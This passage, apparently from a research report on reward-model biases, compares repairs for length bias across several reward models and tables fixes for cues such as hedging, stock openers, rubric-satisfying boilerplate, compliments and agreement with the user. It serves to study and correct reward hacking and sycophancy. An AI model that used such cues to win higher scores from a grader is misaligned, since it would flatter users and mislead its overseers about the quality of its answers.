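Past attempts to correct length bias are a warning for anyone correcting other cues. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers curated their data to remove the preference. Fein and colleagues tested the outcome on school mathematics problems by pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model picked the correct answer.

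| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Wordy, after deleting the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model rewarded wordiness, while all four newer ones penalised it enough to make more mistakes. Deleting a direction reduced the problem in the older and newer models, because the method removes the influence of wordiness whether a model rewards or penalises it. Adding training pairs in which the wordier response is rejected would have helped the older model but harmed the newer ones.

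A repair can also overshoot if it is designed to remove all correlation between hedging and scores. In Zhou and colleagues' data, chatbots' hedged answers were right 32% of the time and their boosted answers 53%. A perfect grader that gave 1 point for a correct answer and ignored wording would average 0.32 on hedged answers and 0.53 on boosted ones, so its scores would correlate with hedging even though hedging never affected them. Forcing that correlation to zero would mean giving hedged answers about 0.21 extra points, which would bias an unbiased grader toward hedging.

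Counterfactual pairs are a safer target, as long as the test set includes cases where the cue is warranted, such as a hedge on a wrong answer. Otherwise a developer could mistake an overcorrected reward model for a repaired one.

### Matching the repair to the cue

| Cue | Repair with the best evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on short factual answers | Deleting a direction | Can shrink the scale of the scores |
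| Stated confidence | Deleting part of a direction | The right strength varies by model |
| Jargon and vagueness | Extra pairs in which the cue loses | Easy to overshoot |
| Stock openers | Swapping answers between prompts | Lower accuracy on reasoning |
| Openers in place of an answer | Retraining the judge | Untested strings may still work |
| Stock text that satisfies a rubric | Rubric dropout | Slows exploitation without stopping it |
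| Agreement with the user | None | Deletion also removes useful agreement |

The table omits compliments because these studies didn't test a repair for them separately from agreement. Compliments may be easier to deal with than agreement. "What a brilliant question!" fits any prompt, so swapping answers between prompts should expose a reward model that favours it. In the chat models that Vennemeyer and colleagues examined, the direction for praise was nearly unrelated to the directions for agreement. If the same is true of reward models, deleting the praise direction might remove a preference for compliments without affecting how the models score answers that agree with a user who is right.
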